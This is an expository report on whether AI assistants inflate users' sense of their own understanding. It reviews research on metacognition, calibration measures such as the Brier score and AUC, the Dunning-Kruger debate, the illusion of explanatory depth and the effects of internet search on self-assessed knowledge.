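# Whether AI assistants inflate users' sense of their own understanding

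## Understanding, the sense of understanding, and calibration

People who ask an AI assistant for an explanation also form an opinion of how much they have learned from it, and that opinion can be wrong. Suppose someone thinking of replacing a gas boiler asks how a heat pump works. The assistant explains clearly that a fluid with a very low boiling point runs through an outdoor coil, where it takes up heat from the air and evaporates. A compressor squeezes the vapour, which makes it hotter. The vapour gives off its heat indoors and turns back into liquid, a valve lowers the pressure, and the cycle starts again. The person reads this in half a minute without getting stuck and feels that they understand heat pumps.

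Someone who easily follows the steps of how a heat pump works may understand it, but may also be unable to say why squeezing a gas heats it, why the pump delivers more heat than the electricity it uses, or why it does worse in a hard frost. Psychologists call judging and steering one's own thinking metacognition. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues, 2023), a review of how well doctors assess themselves, divides metacognition into monitoring (working out what one knows) and control (deciding what to do about it). Errors in monitoring matter because they affect control. In experiments the paper reviews, people's judgments of what they knew influenced what they studied next and for how long, so someone who wrongly thinks they have understood heat pumps is likely to stop asking about them.

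In this report, an assistant is a conversational AI system built on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text how to produce more of it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. After this initial training, developers train the model further, partly on human judgments. People compare answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. A rater can tell whether an answer is clear, pleasant and apparently correct, but not whether a reader could reconstruct it a week later. Very many people read these answers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

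### Four judgments and what would show them wrong

"I understand heat pumps" can express at least four different judgments, and a person can be right about one while badly wrong about another.

People who say they understand something may mean that they could explain it. A researcher can check this by taking the assistant's answer away, asking them to write out each step and what causes it, and having someone who knows the subject grade the result. If they rated themselves six out of seven and the grader gives them a three, they overestimated how well they could explain it. Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth work roughly this way.

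They may instead be judging the answers they reached with the assistant's help. Suppose our boiler owner asks what size of heat pump the house needs, whether the radiators are suitable and what it will cost to run, and ends up with ten answers, nine of which they believe are right. We check this judgment against the aided score, the number of those ten answers that are correct, so it can be accurate even if the owner understands nothing about heat pumps.

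A third possibility is that they are forecasting what they could do later without the assistant. Only a later test with no assistant, which gives the unaided score, can show that forecast wrong. Its accuracy depends a good deal on when people make it. In the meta-analysis that Fraundorf and colleagues cite, people's predictions of what they would remember correlated 0.42 with later performance when they made them straight after studying, and 0.75 when they made them after a delay. Immediately after reading a clear answer is therefore a bad time to make the forecast.

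Finally, people have to judge whether they know enough to answer at all. Someone whose neighbour asks if a heat pump would keep an old stone cottage warm can give an opinion or say they don't know. They can err by giving a wrong answer or by holding back a right one, and the second error is hard to observe because there is no answer to mark. Fraundorf and colleagues describe a method that the psychologists Koriat and Goldsmith used to detect it. Participants first answered general-knowledge questions, losing money for each wrong answer but nothing for a blank. Then they went through the questions again and had to answer every one. They were much less likely to be right on the questions they had left blank than on those they had answered, so people do have some idea of what they don't know.

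Trust in the assistant, meaning a belief about how often the machine is right, is different from all four. *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2025) measured trust separately from people's estimates of their own performance. In the experiment, 246 people solved 20 logic problems from the American law-school entrance test with the help of ChatGPT, running a 2024 model. Afterwards they guessed on average that they had solved 16.5 problems with ChatGPT, that they would have solved 11.6 without it, and that ChatGPT alone would have solved 17.7. In fact they solved 13.0, and ChatGPT alone averaged 13.7. They therefore overestimated ChatGPT's score by about four points and their own aided score by about three and a half. The guess about ChatGPT alone is a rough figure, because its spread is wider than a 20-point scale allows, so some people must have entered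 impossible numbers. Nobody in the experiment took the test unaided, so the 11.6 can't be checked directly, though an earlier sample of 3,543 people averaged 9.5 on the same problems.

Trust and self-judgment were both high in that experiment, but they need not move together. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review of work on AI and self-assessment, Koch (2026) describes a 249-person experiment by He, Kuiper and Gadiraju in which people who overestimated their own competence tended to turn down AI advice they should have taken. Koch proposes that assistants separate four things that used to go together: the quality of what a person produces, what they understand, how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and how able they think they are. On this account, people see the polished output and revise their view of themselves to match. This is still a hypothesis, and much of the evidence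 Koch gathers for it addresses only one part at a time.

### Measuring how well people judge themselves

To measure self-judgment, an experimenter needs two values for each question i. The first is the person's confidence in their answer, pᵢ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the second is the outcome, oᵢ, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The confidence has to be a probability. As Fraundorf and colleagues point out, we can't tell whether a doctor who feels "somewhat confident" is overconfident, because the phrase doesn't correspond to any particular share of right answers.

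Overestimation is average confidence minus the share of answers that are right:

Overestimation = (1/n) Σ pᵢ − (1/n) Σ oᵢ

An experimenter can also ask each person for a single guess at their total score, as Fernandes and colleagues did, and subtract the actual score from the guess. A negative result means the person underestimated themselves.

Calibration is a stricter standard. A person is well calibrated if about 70% of the answers they gave a confidence of 70% are right, and so on at every other level. Zero overestimation does not guarantee this, since too much confidence on hard questions can cancel out too little on easy ones. If the person used confidence level cₖ on nₖ of the questions and got a share sₖ of those right, then

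Calibration error = (1/n) Σ nₖ (cₖ − sₖ)²

Discrimination is something else again: being more confident when right than when wrong. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, or AUC (ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic). Pick a cut-off, say 70%, and treat every answer at or above it as one the person vouches for. Some of the right answers will clear the cut-off and so will some of the wrong ones. Plot the first share against the second, slide the cut-off from the top of the scale to the bottom, and the points trace out the curve. The area beneath it has a simple reading. It is the chance that a right answer picked at random got more confidence than a wrong answer picked at random, counting ties as half. For someone with R right answers and W wrong ones,

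AUC = (pairs in which the right answer got more confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / (R × W)

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every right answer outranked every wrong one.

The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is sensitive to calibration and discrimination at once. It is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

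Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. The score has one property that makes it especially useful. Suppose a person really believes that their answer has a chance q of being right, but states p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

and only the first term on the right depends on what they say. It vanishes when p equals q, so exaggeration and false modesty both cost them. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

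Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each answer ten questions about heat pumps and get six right. Ana reports 90% confidence in every answer, Ben reports 60% in every answer, and Carla reports 90% in the six she gets right and 20% in the four she gets wrong.

| | Average confidence | Overestimation | Calibration error | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 90% | 30 points | 0.09 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
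| Ben | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.24 |
| Carla | 62% | 2 points | 0.022 | 1 | 0.022 |

Ana's six small errors and four large ones give her a Brier score of (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. Ben's score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and Carla's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.2²)/10 = 0.022.

Ben is the interesting case. He has no overestimation at all and, by the definition above, perfect calibration, yet his Brier score is much nearer to Ana's than to Carla's. The reason becomes visible if one splits the score into parts. With s for the overall share of right answers,

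Brier score = calibration error + s(1 − s) − (1/n) Σ nₖ (sₖ − s)²

The middle term is 0.24 for all three, because each got six out of ten. The last term is the credit for sorting right answers from wrong ones. Ana and Ben get none. Ben knows that about four of his answers are wrong, but not which four. Carla knows which of hers are wrong, so she gets the full 0.24, which leaves only her calibration error. That error is small. She says 90% where she is always right and 20% where she is always wrong, so she is slightly underconfident about her right answers and slightly overconfident about her wrong ones.

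Which of these skills matters more depends on the decision. Some researchers who study doctors see general overconfidence as the main danger, while Eva and Regehr have argued that doctors rarely need to grade themselves overall and mostly need to spot the particular cases that call for slowing down. Fraundorf and colleagues, who use the word resolution for discrimination, think both skills are worth having and note that few studies compare them directly. The boiler owner can use an estimate of how many of the ten answers are likely to be wrong to decide whether to pay an engineer to go over the whole plan, but has to tell the right answers from the wrong ones to choose which figure to double-check first.

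With an assistant's help, people in the law-school-test experiment showed little discrimination between their right and wrong answers. Their average confidence was 82 out of 100 on problems they got right and 77 on problems they got wrong, and individual AUCs clustered around 0.6. Fernandes and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between a person's AUC and the gap between their estimated and actual scores. People who overestimated their totals by more were about as good at picking out their own mistakes as people who overestimated by less, so a remedy for one problem might do nothing for the other.

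### The Dunning-Kruger pattern

Koch's review is intended to correct the common claim that AI makes the Dunning-Kruger effect worse. The effect is named after Kruger and Dunning, who gave people tests of humour, grammar and logic and asked how they thought they had done (*Unskilled and unaware of it*, 1999). On average, people in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile but placed themselves at the 62nd. They explained this by arguing that getting an answer right takes largely the same knowledge as noticing that it is wrong. For example, someone who thinks a heat pump makes heat the way a toaster does will answer questions about running costs wrongly and see nothing odd about the answers. In support of this explanation, Kruger and Dunning reported that training people in the skill made them better at recognising their own limits.

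The error looks larger in percentiles than in raw scores. PsyPost's *Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (2023) reports that on the 20-question logic test, the bottom quarter got about 10 right and the top quarter about 17. Both groups guessed about 14, so the bottom quarter overestimated their scores by about four questions and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about three.

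Part of the usual graph, which plots average self-estimates against average scores for each quarter of the group, would appear even if everybody had equally good insight. The cause is regression to the mean, the tendency of people picked out for an extreme result on one measure to be less extreme on another. Imagine a 20-question test with an average score of 12, on which half of the variation between people comes from skill and half from luck: which questions came up, which guesses landed. Look at the people who scored 8. Some belong there and others had a bad day, and on average their skill is worth about 10. Now suppose that everyone knows their own skill perfectly. The people who scored 8 will guess 10 and look overconfident by two points, and the people who scored 16 will guess 14 and look too modest by two. Let everyone also flatter themselves by two points, as people commonly do when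 they rate themselves, and the low scorers guess 12, which is four too high, while the high scorers guess 16 and are spot on. This is close to the classic picture, and nobody in it lacks insight. In general, with m for the average score, r for the share of the variation that comes from skill and b for the flattery that everyone shares,

Apparent overestimation at score x = b + (1 − r)(m − x)

which rises as x falls whenever luck plays any part.

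In *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) argued that a graph grouping people into quarters by ability cannot show how much of the effect is an artefact, and proposed two tests that could. If low ability damages insight, self-estimates should scatter more widely around the trend at the low end, and the line relating self-estimates to ability should curve. They asked 929 people to rate their own intelligence, gave them a reasoning test, and found neither pattern. They concluded that the effect may hold for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier reports suggested.

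Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, went further and called the effect entirely an artefact. They argued that a student who usually gets 95 out of 100 has plenty of room to guess too low and hardly any to guess too high, and that the reverse holds near zero. They modelled the predictions of 665 economics students in Moscow as the true grade plus random noise, cut off at the limits of the scale, and got the familiar curve. Their conclusion seems stronger than the fit justifies, though. The model matched the data almost perfectly only when the noise had a spread of about 30 points, while the students' actual errors had a spread of about 13. With noise of about 13 points, the model tracked the weaker students well and the stronger ones less well.

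The null result is also open to doubt. In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) points out that participants rated themselves on a scale of 25 boxes, which Gignac and Zajenkowski then converted to IQ points in equal steps. A mark in box 20 became an IQ of 135, the 99th percentile, but the participant more likely meant roughly the 80th percentile, an IQ of about 112. The conversion exaggerates errors at the top of the scale and shrinks them at the bottom, which could hide the difference the test was meant to detect. Hiller did not reanalyse the data and concedes that the argument rests on a guess about what participants meant.

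The most informative evidence comes from Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021). In *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, they repeated the grammar and logic tests with about 3,500 people each and compared two models of how people guess how well they did. In both, people combine their impressions of each answer with a prior belief about their ability, and that alone pulls low scorers' guesses up and high scorers' guesses down. One model assumes that everybody is equally good at telling whether an answer was right, and the other that low scorers are worse at it. The second model fitted better on both tests, but the difference it implies is modest. On the logic test, the best-fitting chance of misjudging one's own answer fell from 50% (pure guessing) for someone who got nothing right to 35% even for someone with full marks.

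Later work mostly points the same way. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites a study by Feld and colleagues that grouped economics students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam whose score they were guessing, so that bad luck on the exam did not decide who landed in the bottom group. The effect was smaller but still present. Adamecz, Ilieva and Shure (2025), in *Revisiting the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, reduced the role of luck by combining 18 tests that 4,429 British people took between the ages of 5 and 16. They found the bend that Gignac and Zajenkowski had not found, although their self-ratings came from coarse questions, such as whether a teenager agrees that they are clever. In *Less-Intelligent and Unaware?*, however, the scatter test showed an effect for verbal intelligence but not for numerical, spatial or general intelligence.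 Low and high scorers probably do differ in insight on some tasks, but by less than the famous graph implies.

The statistician Andrew Gelman adds in *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression* (2021) that low scorers do overestimate their results, whatever the cause, and Dunning makes the same point. The overestimate can still lead to bad planning, as when a student expects a B and gets a D.

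The objection applies to research on assistants whenever a study sorts people by their aided score. When everyone uses the same model, the scores bunch together. In the law-school-test experiment, the second quarter of participants all got exactly 14, the third quarter exactly 15, and the top group exactly 16. Differences that small are probably due largely to luck, and comparisons between such groups will be misleading. The average error for a whole group is safer to use, because the luck term in the formula above adds to the errors of low scorers and subtracts just as much from those of high scorers, so it cancels and only b remains. Whether assistants inflate people's sense of their own understanding depends mostly on whether b is larger for people who used an assistant than for similar people who did not.

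## The illusion of explanatory depth

People often think they can explain how everyday things work in more detail than they can, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Because people make this error even without an AI assistant, researchers have to measure an assistant's effect against that baseline. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University named the illusion in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), a set of twelve studies. Later researchers mostly adapted their procedure, including those who tested people who had just asked a chatbot.

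### Rating, explaining and rating again

Rozenblit and Keil's first study had only 16 participants, all students at Yale. They first learned to use a scale from 1 to 7, with a crossbow as the example for shallow, partial and deep understanding. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that participants in this procedure rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, and then explained in writing how four of them worked, step by step, including how each step caused the next.

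After each explanation, participants rated their understanding again. According to the philosopher Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, this rating was of how much they had known at the start, so they were correcting their first answer. They then answered a diagnostic question that experts consider central to understanding the device, and gave another rating. Finally, they read a short but thorough expert account and rated their initial knowledge again in light of it.

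Each stage can reveal a different kind of ignorance. Suppose the boiler owner from the previous section rates their understanding of heat pumps at 5. Writing out the steps, they get as far as the compressor, can't say why squeezing a gas heats it, and lower their rating to 4. The diagnostic question is why the pump does worse in a hard frost. Their explanation skipped this, so they go down to 3. They then read in the expert account that ice forms on the outdoor coil and that the pump has to run in reverse for a while to melt it. They hadn't known they were missing this, and they settle on 2.

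The real participants behaved much like this. Ylikoski reports that in several studies, ratings dropped strongly as participants re-rated their understanding, and that they were often shocked by how little they knew. But the drop after explaining alone can be modest. In three larger online experiments described below, people lowered their ratings by between 0.2 and 0.4 points on the same seven-point scale after explaining something.

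Rozenblit and Keil also asked people about facts (such as national capitals), procedures (such as cooking pasta), stories (the plots of films) and natural phenomena (such as earthquakes). The illusion appeared for natural phenomena, but it was much weaker for facts and stories than for devices, and absent for procedures. General overconfidence should have led people to lower their ratings of their own knowledge in those areas too, so the illusion seems to be something more, at least for these kinds of knowledge.

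One reason for the difference may be that when people rate their knowledge of a fact, such as the capital of Brazil, they can test themselves by trying to recall it. But they can easily rate their understanding of a zipper without trying to work through its mechanism.

The result for stories is less secure than the result for procedures. Meyers (2024), in *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a doctoral thesis with six preregistered experiments, found that people lowered their ratings after explaining the plots of familiar films but not after explaining common procedures.

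### Why people overrate their explanations

One proposed cause is that people mistake an overview for an understanding of the mechanism. Ylikoski, following Keil, gives the example of a car's brakes. Someone who knows that the brakes stop the car does understand something about it, and the satisfaction of that understanding can carry over to the brake lines and pads, about which they know nothing. Labels contribute to the illusion, because a person who can say "compressor" at the right point in an account of heat pumps may not notice that they can't describe what happens at that step.

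The wording of the question can lead people to overrate their understanding. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker may ask "How does this work?" to find out which button to press, not to learn about radio waves. People who rate their understanding of "how a zipper works" may likewise be rating how well they can use one. As the title says, ratings go down when the question is clearly about the mechanism.

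*Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) also suggests that part of the apparent illusion may come from people reading the question loosely. In one experiment, 240 people rated their understanding of six devices without being told what "understanding" meant, and the average was 3.99. In the next, a new group rated the same devices after reading that it meant being able to say precisely how each step causes the next, and the average was about 3.5. That difference is larger than the drop in either group's ratings after they tried to explain a device. The comparison is only suggestive, however, because the two groups were different people recruited at different times.

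Another cause is that many devices have visible mechanisms. When you look at a bicycle, you can see where the chain goes, and it is easy to believe you would know this without looking. Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion most robust where the mechanism is visible. In *The science of cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson asked people to show where a bicycle's frame, pedals and chain go. Many produced bicycles that could not have worked, for example with a chain around both wheels, which would stop the front one from steering. Visible parts can't be the whole cause, though, because the illusion also appears for things like earthquakes, whose mechanism nobody can watch.

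Keil's other two causes are that people seldom have to explain how things work, so they have few past failures to learn from, and that they can't easily tell when an explanation is finished. A question about a capital city has a one-name answer, but an explanation of a heat pump could stop at "it moves heat indoors" or go on to the thermodynamics of the fluid.

Adam Alter, Daniel Oppenheimer and Jeffrey Zemla proposed a more general cause in *Missing the trees for the forest* (2010). They argued that when people judge how well they understand something concrete, they think abstractly, about what it is for. Across six studies, the illusion was smaller among people who habitually thought in concrete terms and among those the experimenters had led to think that way. They also found the illusion in people's knowledge of the politics behind their vote, where there is no device to look at.

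A later test gives this account only weak support. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, reasoned that if feeling powerful makes people think more abstractly, it should also enlarge the illusion. In three preregistered studies with 607 people, they found the illusion for devices, but power had little effect on it, though it made people more overconfident in general. Alter and colleagues could still be right, because power may do little to make people think more abstractly.

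People may also count what they could easily look up as something they know. Researchers have studied this with internet search.

### Explaining one thing lowers ratings of others

On the standard interpretation, people's ratings of their own understanding fall because explaining exposes a specific gap. You try to explain a zipper, discover that you don't know what the slider does to the teeth, and lower your rating for zippers. This shouldn't change how well you think you understand a speedometer.

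Meyers and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the procedure. Their 240 participants rated their understanding of six devices (a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch), explained one chosen at random, and then rated all six again. Ratings fell by 0.39 points for the explained device and by 0.54 for the other five. The ratings of the unexplained devices clearly fell, but the researchers warn against concluding that explaining a different device lowers a rating more, because which drop was larger varied from device to device.

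Explaining a sewing machine may reveal a gap in understanding that also applies to zippers. Meyers and colleagues tested this by asking participants how similar each pair of devices was, and found that similarity did not predict how far self-rated understanding fell. The test is weak because participants judged general resemblance, not whether two devices work on the same principle, and they rated all the pairs as fairly similar.

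Two other explanations for the lower ratings remained. People might rate themselves lower the second time regardless of what they did in between, as often happens with questions about oneself. Or they might learn from the request for a causal chain what the researchers meant by "understanding", and so answer a harder question the second time. The second and third experiments addressed both possibilities. Everyone read the strict definition of understanding before each rating, and some participants wrote a paragraph describing a bedroom instead of an explanation. The third experiment also used a more varied list of topics: zippers, speedometers, snow, earthquakes, and the effects of immigration and of trade with China.

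| Experiment and items rated | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the item explained | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1: the five others | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2: the item explained | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2: the five others | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2: all six, after copying a text | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3: the item explained | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
| 3: the five others | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
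| 3: all six, after copying a text | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who copied a text learned nothing about zippers or snow, but their ratings fell too, so the effect of explaining is how much further ratings fell among people who explained something. For the explained item, this difference was 0.17 points in the second experiment and 0.06 in the third. For the other five items, it was 0.25 and 0.27. The figures for the explained item are less certain because each person explained only one thing. Judging by the scatter in the first experiment, they could easily be off by 0.1 or more in either direction, so the true effect in the third experiment might be zero or as large as the effect on the other items.

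There are two reasons to be cautious about this subtraction. First, more people ended up in the copying groups than in the explaining groups (145 against 119 in the third experiment), which suggests that some of those asked to explain dropped out, and those who stayed may have been more reflective. Meyers and colleagues reply that this would predict larger effects in the third experiment, where more people had dropped out, but the effects were smaller. Second, they note that control groups in earlier research usually showed no fall, so the drop after copying may be related to rating six things twice and may not occur in every version of the procedure.

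Meyers concludes in a thesis that failing to explain something makes people notice gaps in their knowledge of it and, for a while, feel less knowledgeable about most other things too.

The evidence for the first of the two effects comes from the explanations. Meyers had ChatGPT grade them and compared each grade with the person's initial rating of how well they understood the item. People whose explanations fell further short of their initial rating lowered that rating more. This held only for the item they had explained, as expected if they were responding to what they had just written. Some of the correlation is built in, though, because the initial rating is used to calculate both the shortfall and the drop. Anyone who happened to choose too high a number at the start will tend to score high on both.

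If explaining an item lowered people's confidence in that item on top of a general drop in confidence, its rating should have fallen furthest on average, and in these experiments it did not. The specific effect could still exist if some people explained their item better than they expected. They would have a reason to keep its rating up while their confidence about everything else fell, which would offset the drop among people who discovered a gap in their understanding. So the standard reading may well describe what happens to some people, even though it can't account for most of the average fall.

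When Meyers added common procedures to the lists from the second and third experiments, participants showed no illusion. If the fall in ratings simply measured a gap in someone's knowledge of zippers, the other items on the list should not matter much. People seem to rate their understanding partly by comparison with what they have just been thinking about.

### Political policies and the change in attitude

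The procedure's best-known application is in politics. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), Philip Fernbach, Todd Rogers, Craig Fox and Steven Sloman asked Americans how well they understood policies such as a national flat tax and merit-based pay for teachers, and how strongly they supported or opposed them. Participants then explained in detail how some of the policies would work, and answered both questions again.

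Fernbach and colleagues reported that after people tried to explain how policies would work, they said they understood them less well than they had thought, and their positions became more moderate. Neither change occurred when people listed reasons for their position instead. That makes sense, because someone can have a reason for wanting a flat tax ("it's fairer") without knowing how the government would collect it. In a further experiment, people who had explained a policy were less willing to donate to a group campaigning on it. Fernbach and colleagues concluded that a false sense of understanding helps to keep political views extreme.

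Only the first step of this claim, that explaining a policy makes people feel they understand it less well, has held up well. In 2021, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered replications under the title *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, using larger samples and staying close to the original second and third experiments. Participants again reported understanding policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become more moderate.

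So people can learn that they don't understand a policy and still support it just as strongly. This can be reasonable. Someone who favours a flat tax because they think everyone should pay the same share learns nothing about fairness from being unable to describe the tax forms. Someone who favours it because they predict it would raise more money has more reason to reconsider. A lower rating of one's own understanding is not evidence of a change of mind, so researchers interested in both need to measure them separately.

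Explaining one topic may also lower people's ratings of how well they understand others. Meyers and colleagues cite work by Roeder and Nelson (2015) in which explaining how a flat tax might work lowered people's ratings of how well they understood merit pay for teachers. Roeder and Nelson got mixed results on whether explaining the same policy or a different one lowers ratings more, and they had no comparison group that explained nothing.

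### What a fall in ratings proves about the first rating

The rate, explain, rate again procedure collects two self-ratings but no independent score, so the drop between them may not equal the error in the first. Suppose the boiler owner rates their understanding of heat pumps at 5, writes an explanation, and lowers the rating to 3. If an engineer grading the explanation on the same scale gives it a 3, the first rating was two points too high and the second is correct. If the engineer gives it a 5, the first rating was correct, and struggling to put the explanation into words led the owner to underrate their understanding. If the engineer gives it a 4, the first rating was one point too high and the second is one point too low.

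The spillover to unexplained items gives us reason to take the last two possibilities seriously. People who have just failed to explain how a helicopter works also lower their rating for zippers, though they have learned nothing new about zippers. The lower rating may be justified if the failure reminds them that they generally know less about machines than they assume. But they may also just be discouraged, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

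A rating that doesn't change proves even less. The person who thinks a heat pump works like a toaster can write a fluent, entirely wrong explanation and give themselves another 5, for the reason Kruger and Dunning gave. The diagnostic question and the expert account in Rozenblit and Keil's procedure can catch such errors, but explaining alone often won't. This limits what an assistant could achieve just by asking users to explain things back.

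A fall does show that people did little checking before they gave the first rating, since a few minutes of trying to explain, with no new information from anyone, was enough to change it. Lawson's bicycle study and the link Meyers found between the fall and the quality of the explanation are good independent reasons to think that first ratings are often too high. But to measure how much too high they are, a researcher has to grade the explanation and compare the grade with the first rating, on a scale that the person and the grader understand in the same way.

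## Mistaking access to information for knowledge

A person with a phone can answer almost any factual question within a minute, and may mistake being able to find out for knowing. Suppose a neighbour asks the boiler owner whether a heat pump can also heat the bath water. An owner who would have to look up the explanation can correctly say "I can find out", but is mistaken if they say "I know how that works" and mean that they already know the explanation.

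To state the error exactly, let u be the chance that someone could answer a question from memory alone, and a the chance that they could answer it with a search engine. Asked about u, a person who confuses the two gives a figure somewhere in between:

Judged unaided chance = u + w(a − u)

Let w be the share of a search engine's contribution that people credit to themselves. If someone could answer 30% of questions about heat pumps from memory (u) and 90% with a phone (a), and w is a quarter, they will put their unaided chance at 45%. The error is w(a − u), so for a given w it grows as the search engine improves. It should also spread to topics the person has never looked up, because the search engine covers those too.

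People can also overestimate their aided score, by thinking that the answers they write with a browser open are better than they are. This overestimate does not involve confusion about what they know without the browser, but it is all that some experiments cited as evidence of that confusion measured.

### Knowledge that other people hold

Relying on someone else to know things is usually sensible. The psychologist Daniel Wegner studied how couples do this. For example, one partner keeps track of birthdays, the other knows how to bleed the radiators, and each remembers what to ask the other. Wegner called this transactive memory, and *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration* describes how researchers later extended the idea to teams. A transactive memory system consists of what each member knows and what each believes about who knows what.

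People rely on the internet to remember things for them, but as Akgun and Toker (2025) point out in *Modeling Changes in Individuals’ Cognitive Self-Esteem With and Without Access to Search*, they are never asked to remember anything in return. Using a search engine therefore won't reveal that they have forgotten how to bleed a radiator, as a question from a spouse might.

Sparrow, Liu and Wegner argued in 2011 that people had already formed a partnership of this kind with computers. They reported that people remembered less of what they typed if they expected the computer to save it, and that hard questions brought computers to mind. Neither result is secure. According to KQED's *Recent studies on the Google effect add to evidence that the internet is making us dumber*, many researchers failed to find that people remember deleted information better than saved information. A replication study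 of the hard-question result, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a “Google Stroop effect”*, did not conclusively support it. Gong and Yang (2024), in *Google effects on memory*, found a moderate average effect across 35 comparisons, but individual effects ranged from −0.85 to 4.38 standard deviations. The average is also hard to interpret because the outcomes included memory, self-esteem and brain measurements. Even if people do store less in memory, they could still judge correctly how much they have stored.

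There is better evidence that people's sense of their own understanding depends on what others know. In *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* (2016), Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described unfamiliar natural phenomena to participants, such as a rock that glows in the dark, without explaining them. Some participants read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. People rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood it, although they had learned nothing about how it worked.

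In the second of their four experiments, Sloman and Rabb told some people that scientists had explained the glowing rock but kept the explanation secret, and the effect disappeared. This result counts against one defense of those participants, which is that a rock scientists have explained probably obeys familiar physics, so a layperson's guess about it is more likely to be right. That reasoning applies equally when the explanation is secret. Secrecy removes access to the explanation, so a equals u in the formula above and people have nothing to take credit for.

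The effect is small in absolute terms. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Believing That Others Understand Helps Us Feel That We Do, Too*, people who believed that scientists understood the phenomenon rated their own understanding at only 1.90 on average, well short of claiming expertise. The effect is not limited to Americans. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan wondered whether a more collectivist society would differ, but found the same pattern in China.

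### Searching for one thing and rating another

People who look up how a zipper works may be right to rate their understanding of zippers more highly afterwards. In *Searching for explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil therefore asked people about subjects they had not looked up. In the basic procedure, half the participants searched the internet for explanations and the other half dealt with the same questions without it. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated matters, such as why cloudy nights are warmer or how tornadoes form, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher describes the result, which rests on nine experiments, as an illusion in which people count information on the internet as their own knowledge.

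Much of the series went into ruling out other explanations. Searchers might have spent longer on the task or read better material, so in one version the experimenters gave the comparison group the text that the searchers were sent to find, and matched the time. The difference remained. It also remained when the search turned up no answer, so the searchers can't simply have been pleased with what they had found. But people became more confident only after actively searching for information, and not after following a link to the same information, as Flanagin and Lew (2022) summarise the result in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*.

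These controls complicate the idea that access alone inflates self-ratings. Someone who follows a link has the same internet access as someone who types a query, so a is the same for both, but w, the share they credit to themselves, differs. The failed searches also show that using a tool can inflate self-ratings even when it has just been no help, provided people still believe it is generally useful.

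Eliseev and Marsh (2023), an independent team at Duke University, ran four experiments on the same comparison in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, and the pictures on the web pages did not account for the difference. This replication is valuable because both groups had the content, but it does not show which group's ratings were more accurate. *Searching for Information in the Digital Age*, a Duke dissertation with nine experiments that also covers translations and word searches, concludes that searching changes people's self-judgments according to the cues they encounter, so searching probably has no single effect.

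This evidence doesn't rule out another possibility. People who have just found an explanation may feel capable in general, and so expect to be able to explain tornadoes too. They would then be overrating themselves without confusing their memory with the internet. Ratings alone can't distinguish between these two accounts.

### Forecasting a test without the internet

In eight experiments published in 2021, Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin had people answer general-knowledge questions either with Google or from memory. In some of the experiments, they then predicted how they would do on a new test without Google. Reynolds (2021), in *We mistake information we've googled for our own knowledge*, reports that the people who had used Google predicted higher scores but did no better than the others, so the difference between the two groups' predictions was error.

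It is less clear that using Google causes the error. People who answer ten questions from memory find out how many they can't answer, and this may bring their forecasts down to a sensible level. If so, people who go straight to Google overestimate themselves because they miss a correction that everyone needs, not because searching inflates their opinion of themselves.

When Ward added a 25-second delay to the search engine, the effect disappeared, according to Texas McCombs' *We're Not as Smart as Google Makes Us Think We Are*. One interpretation is that an answer feels like one's own memory only when it arrives quickly. But 25 seconds is also long enough for people to notice that they can't recall the answer.

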